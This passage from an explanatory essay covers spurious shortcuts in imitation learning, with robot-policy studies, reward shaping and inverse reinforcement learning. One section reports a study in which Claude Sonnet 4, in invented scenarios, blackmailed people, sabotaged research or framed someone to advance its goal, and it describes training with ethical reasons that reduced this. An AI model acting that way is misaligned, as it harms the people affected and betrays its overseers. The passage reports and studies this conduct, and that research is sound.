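where $I$ measures information and $O$ is the part that the shortcut duplicates. At the first parcel site, the tape carries 0.78 bits about the worker's decision, and the logo duplicates all of it. Nothing is left to reward a policy for looking at the tape. If an engineer edits the images so that half of them show the logo, chosen at random, $O$ falls to zero and the policy needs the tape for all 0.78 bits.

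Liu and colleagues apply this idea to the VLA π0.5 in three ways. They paste a distracting object into the wrist camera's image, away from the arm's path, so the recorded movement is still correct. They add details to the instructions, such as which mug to pick up and where to grasp it. They also cut random movements and failed attempts into short segments and label each with what the robot actually does, such as moving an empty gripper to the left.

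They then used the same 50 arrangements of objects to test each policy on a real robot, which had to put the right object in the right container. In separate trials, they placed a decoy near the wrist camera or made the gripper close on nothing.

| Training | Success | Chose the decoy | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Ordinary, twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
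| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Each success rate comes from 50 trials and has a margin of error of 10 to 14 percentage points, but the main difference is much larger. A policy trained with the changes on 125 demonstrations did as well as an ordinary one trained on 1,000 (48% each). Editing did not help when the team pasted the distracting objects anywhere, including in the arm's path. Success was then 40%, because the recorded movement was sometimes no longer the right one.

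The robot still lifted an empty gripper in about a quarter of the trials. Liu and colleagues point out that a new label can't create behavior that nobody recorded. If no demonstrator ever missed an object, reopened the gripper and tried again, the policy has no example of doing so.

They also propose a score for shortcuts that requires no robot. It compares the policy's predicted movements before and after an edit to its input. Let $N$ be how much the movement changes when it shouldn't, and $S$ the share of the required change that the policy makes when it should, both between 0 and 1. The score is

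$$\frac{2S(1-N)}{S+(1-N)}$$

A policy that ignores its camera has $N = 0$, which looks robust, but it also has $S = 0$ and scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the rank correlation with avoiding failures in the shortcut tests was 0.72 for this score and 0.31 for the ordinary success rate.

Another approach keeps the recordings unchanged but makes the cue harder to use. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. During training, a small classifier is trained to identify the task from the visual features, while the visual part of the network is trained to make the classifier fail. Wen and colleagues used a similar opponent for the copycat problem. The features still contain information about the task, which a new classifier could find afterwards. But they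 keep shifting during training, which makes the instruction the more stable cue.

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) instead supply the missing combinations with a method called CRAFT. Their demonstrations show a robot putting each of four colored cubes on the plate of the same color, so a policy can choose the plate from the cube's color alone. CRAFT pairs an image from the yellow-cube demonstration with an instruction to use the green plate. No recording shows the right movement for that pair, so CRAFT finds a moment in another demonstration when the robot was placing a cube on the green plate. It then combines two of the network's summaries: what to do, taken from the altered pair, and the scene, taken from that other moment. From this combination, the network is trained to predict the movement recorded at that moment.

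The success rates before and after each method were as follows:

| Method | Policy | Changed combinations | Familiar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerigk and colleagues | SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| Gerigk and colleagues | π0 | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| Gerigk and colleagues | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Yang and colleagues | π0.5 | 8% → 84% | 100% → 99% |
| Yang and colleagues | π0 | 3% → 64% | 100% → 94% |

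Such a remedy can reduce performance in familiar conditions, where π0.5 lost 21 points (third row). In one of three training runs, π0.5 also still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the adversarial training partly by looking at success with swapped viewpoints, which a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut couldn't do. When attention to the image was penalized instead, π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of attempts.

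On a real robot, Yang and colleagues used CRAFT to raise π0.5's success on new combinations from 9 to 43 of 60 attempts, and its success on familiar ones did not fall below 19 of 20. In simulated tasks with three steps instead of two, success on new combinations was only 32% to 63%. CRAFT needs demonstrations of every individual step, and the steps always have to come in the same order.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which trains a network to separate what is happening in a scene from how the scene looks. The training data shows the same movements with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and image quality. The policy then learns to predict how the task will continue, in terms that don't depend on those alterations. With swapped camera views, the method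 raised success from 0% to 58%. The share of attempts in which the policy did the task associated with the camera view fell from 73% to 5%.

On a broader test with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, the new policy averaged 69.1%, against 57.7% for the best competitor, OpenVLA-OFT. But OpenVLA-OFT did better under changed lighting and backgrounds, and scored 95.3% in the original conditions, against 81.6% for the new policy. The new policy's overall advantage came from camera changes and noise, two of the alterations that Kim and colleagues had included in training.

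These methods all use the demonstrator's recorded actions as the target. They can teach a policy to ignore the logo, but the tape determined what the worker did, so a policy that imitates her more accurately will follow the tape more closely.

An engineer who already knows that the tape is the problem can blur it out along with the logo. If something else in the image shows that a parcel is fragile, such as a wine glass printed on the box, the policy learns that the worker usually handled fragile parcels gently. Because it always takes the most likely action, it protects all 200 of them and outperforms her. If nothing else in the image shows fragility, the policy can learn only that she handled 77% of parcels normally. It then handles every parcel normally and protects none of the fragile ones, whereas the tape rule protected 190.

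### Rewarding outcomes

Copying can average out a demonstrator's slips, but it can't detect a settled habit that is wrong. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this limit to the lack of any reward or other correcting signal. Their algorithm learns from both an expert's demonstrations and reward. It observes which situations an imperfect expert passed through, explores to find which actions lead there, and relies on the expert less wherever its own experience suggests it can do better. In simulated tasks, it earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner without an expert. It could also surpass a flawed expert, which earlier methods of this kind couldn't.

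Whether reinforcement learning overrides a copied rule or strengthens it depends on what the reward measures and where the policy is trained. Suppose the tape policy keeps learning at the first site, earns one point for each parcel it handles correctly, and can detect fragility only from the tape. Of the 230 double-taped parcels, 190 are fragile, so gentle handling earns 0.83 points on average and normal handling earns 0.17. For the other 770, normal handling earns 0.99 and gentle handling 0.01. So if the clone sometimes departed from the worker's rule, it will learn to follow it always.

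Changing the reward can remove the rule. If the reward deducts 100 points for a broken parcel and one point for the time lost to gentle handling, normal handling of a parcel without double tape loses 1.3 points on average (10/770 × 100). The policy then does best by handling every parcel gently, including 800 sturdy ones. The tape rule remains if the reward deducts less than 77 points for a breakage.

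If fragility is visible on camera, the reward can teach the right criterion, but the policy first has to try it. A clone that gives gentle handling a probability of 0.001 for fragile parcels without tape will try it about once in 100,000 parcels at the first site, which receives ten such parcels per thousand. Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the copied policy, which also protects its habits. The best policy under that penalty is

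$$\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o)\, \exp\!\big(r(o,a)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With one point for correct handling, the probability of gentle handling rises from 0.001 to 0.96 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only to 0.13 if $\beta$ is 0.2. An action that the clone never takes stays at zero.

Habits that save time and rarely do harm are especially likely to survive reward-based training. Suppose a car earns reward for quick trips without collisions, and each rolling stop saves two seconds but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. The car saves time at every stop sign, and it has about a 90% chance of making 100,000 practice stops without an extra crash. Unless the reward penalizes rolling stops directly, training will probably reinforce them.

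With language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, also called a preference model, which can have faults of its own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used one to select training examples meant to make Claude, Anthropic's language model, behave better in ethical dilemmas. The examples it selected worked less well than examples that a second model had merely checked to make sure the assistant did nothing wrong. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging proper conduct in that setting. Reinforcement learning with such a preference model could strengthen a fault it shares with the model being trained.

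### Working out what the demonstrator wanted

A method called inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal behind the behavior, expressed as a reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. A machine that knew the worker wanted fragile parcels to arrive intact could drop the tape rule wherever a better method was available. The difficulty is that her behavior fits many goals:

| What the worker wants | How she goes about it | What a machine sharing that goal would do at the second site |
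|---|---|---|
| Fragile parcels to arrive intact | Judges fragility by the tape | Protect all 200 fragile parcels |
| Gentle handling for double-taped parcels | Does exactly what she wants | Handle only double-taped parcels gently |
| Rough handling for double-taped parcels | Always does the opposite of what she wants | Treat double-taped parcels roughly |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |

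All four explanations predict every one of her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behavior alone can't single out one explanation. They describe a person by a goal $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns goals into behavior, so that $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person does. For any goal, some planner produces the observed behavior, for instance one that ignores the goal and always outputs $\pi$. More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of $\pi$. If the worker drops the tape rule after a week of breakages, a fixed routine that includes that change would also explain it.

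Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to break such a tie, favors the wrong explanations here. An explanation is simpler if a shorter computer program can describe its goal and planner. Applying the planner to the goal produces the behavior, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. The explanations in the last three rows of the table come close to that minimum because each needs only a list of what the worker does and a short recipe. The explanation in the first row needs more, including what fragility is and how it relates to tape. Reversing both a goal and its planner adds almost nothing to the length, so a sensible explanation is also hardly simpler than its opposite.

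Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their simplicity results semi-formal and argue that they hold for any reasonable language. They conclude that a machine needs assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that it can't get from behavior alone. People make such assumptions all the time, as the company does when it takes for granted that its worker isn't trying to break things.

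Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how well a machine can infer rewards with only mild assumptions about human biases. They simulated people walking through small grid worlds with rewards on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, some were shortsighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and others were over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. Each type also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions at random.

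In one version of the method, a neural network learned how the simulated people plan from tasks where their goals were known. In another, it started from perfect planning and adjusted its picture of the planner and the goals together. The researchers measured how much of the possible reward a machine would earn by pursuing the inferred goal. These are averages over the six types:

| How the machine models the person | Without noise | With noise |
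|---|---|---|
| Network learns the planner, some goals known | 87% | 92% |
| Network learns the planner, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| Network assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network assumes noisy but unbiased planning | 75% | 85% |
| Exact calculation, no biases assumed | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning people's biases is small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network to imitate planning. Their averages support this only when people's actions contain no noise. In that case, the exact calculation did best even though it was wrong about people's biases, but with noise it did far worse than either learning method. Learning also depended heavily on assuming that people plan almost perfectly. When the network started without that assumption and was given none of the goals, the machine earned almost no reward.

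No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage small errors do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. If actions vary continuously, a model arbitrarily close to the person's real behavior can still lead to a badly wrong goal. But the proof needs a contrived person whose behavior departs from the model precisely at the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition that rules out such cases, the error has a limit:

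$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true goal, written as a list of numbers, and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's behavior $\pi^*$ is from the model $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ increases with how sharply the behavior depends on the goal. Halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the limit on the squared error in the inferred goal.

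Researchers tested this with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. When a machine's model of the players treated them as skilled, its estimate of where they were trying to land was wrong. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers made the model more realistic.

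In that test, the machine was given the players' goal of landing on the pad and had to infer only the pad's position. The proof similarly assumes that perfect knowledge of how the person plans would leave only one possible goal. The parcel company must first determine whether the worker's goal concerns the contents or the tape. If it specifies that only the contents matter, it has already written down most of the goal.

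### Teaching the reasons

The reason for a rule can indicate where the rule stops applying. If the worker's recordings came with a note that senders often double-tape boxes of breakable things, a policy that could use the note might drop the tape rule at a site where senders don't do this. Kutasov and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models.

Researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could advance its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. The researchers think the model was falling back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one scenario, it misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the behavior came from human writing that described fictional machines without recommending their conduct.

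The researchers then compared several sets of training examples:

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with its ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with its ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Assistant advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

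To get the explanations, the team told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to avoid deception, collected its answers, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in all these examples, so the difference between 15% and 3% seems to come from the explanations. The results were similar when every set had 8,000 examples.

In the last set, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the test. Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misbehavior was 19%, so advice on dilemmas did little unless the answers were good. The revision may have improved more than the reasons given in the answers, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

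Training a model on scenarios like the test improved its result on that test, but a model trained on advice did better on a broader check of conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If engineers break the coincidence behind one cue, a robot may likewise pass the test for that cue and still rely on others.

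Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and behavior kept improving during it. This helps when developers want the disposition, but it also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically erase dispositions a model already has.

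Claude wrote these reasons and could check them against a written standard. Recordings of ordinary work include neither reasons nor a standard, and a demonstrator's stated reasons can be as mistaken as those of the stocking shoppers. A policy that learns from a plausible but false explanation may acquire a rule that nobody used. A true explanation can also help identify information missing from the recordings. If the worker mentions that she listens for a rattle, the company can add a microphone.

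### Losing sound knowledge along with the rule

A rule of thumb may work for reasons that nobody has recorded. At the first site, the tape rule means that workers gently handle 40 sturdy parcels that don't seem to need it. Suppose 15 of them hold cans of paint whose lids come loose when the box falls. The company counts broken goods, not leaks, so it regards the gentle handling of all 40 as wasted effort. A policy that sorts by fragility alone would send the paint down the chute with the rest, whether the company had trained it with rewards, by inferring a goal, or by blurring out the tape.

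Removing a whole source of information carries the same risk. Without a wrist camera, Liu and colleagues' robot rarely chose the decoy, but it found the target object in only 48% of attempts, down from 88%.

The company can look for such losses before it replaces the old policy by running both policies on the same 1,000 parcels and examining the 50 cases where they differ. The worker may not be able to explain her method in general, but she might recognize the paint if shown the 40 sturdy boxes with double tape, much as the surgeons described more steps when questioned.

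If she can't explain the difference either, the company can use the new policy on one line and the old one on another, and count complaints of every kind on both. If one in five of the paint parcels leaks under normal handling, the new policy causes three extra leaks per thousand parcels. The company would probably miss them without the second line.
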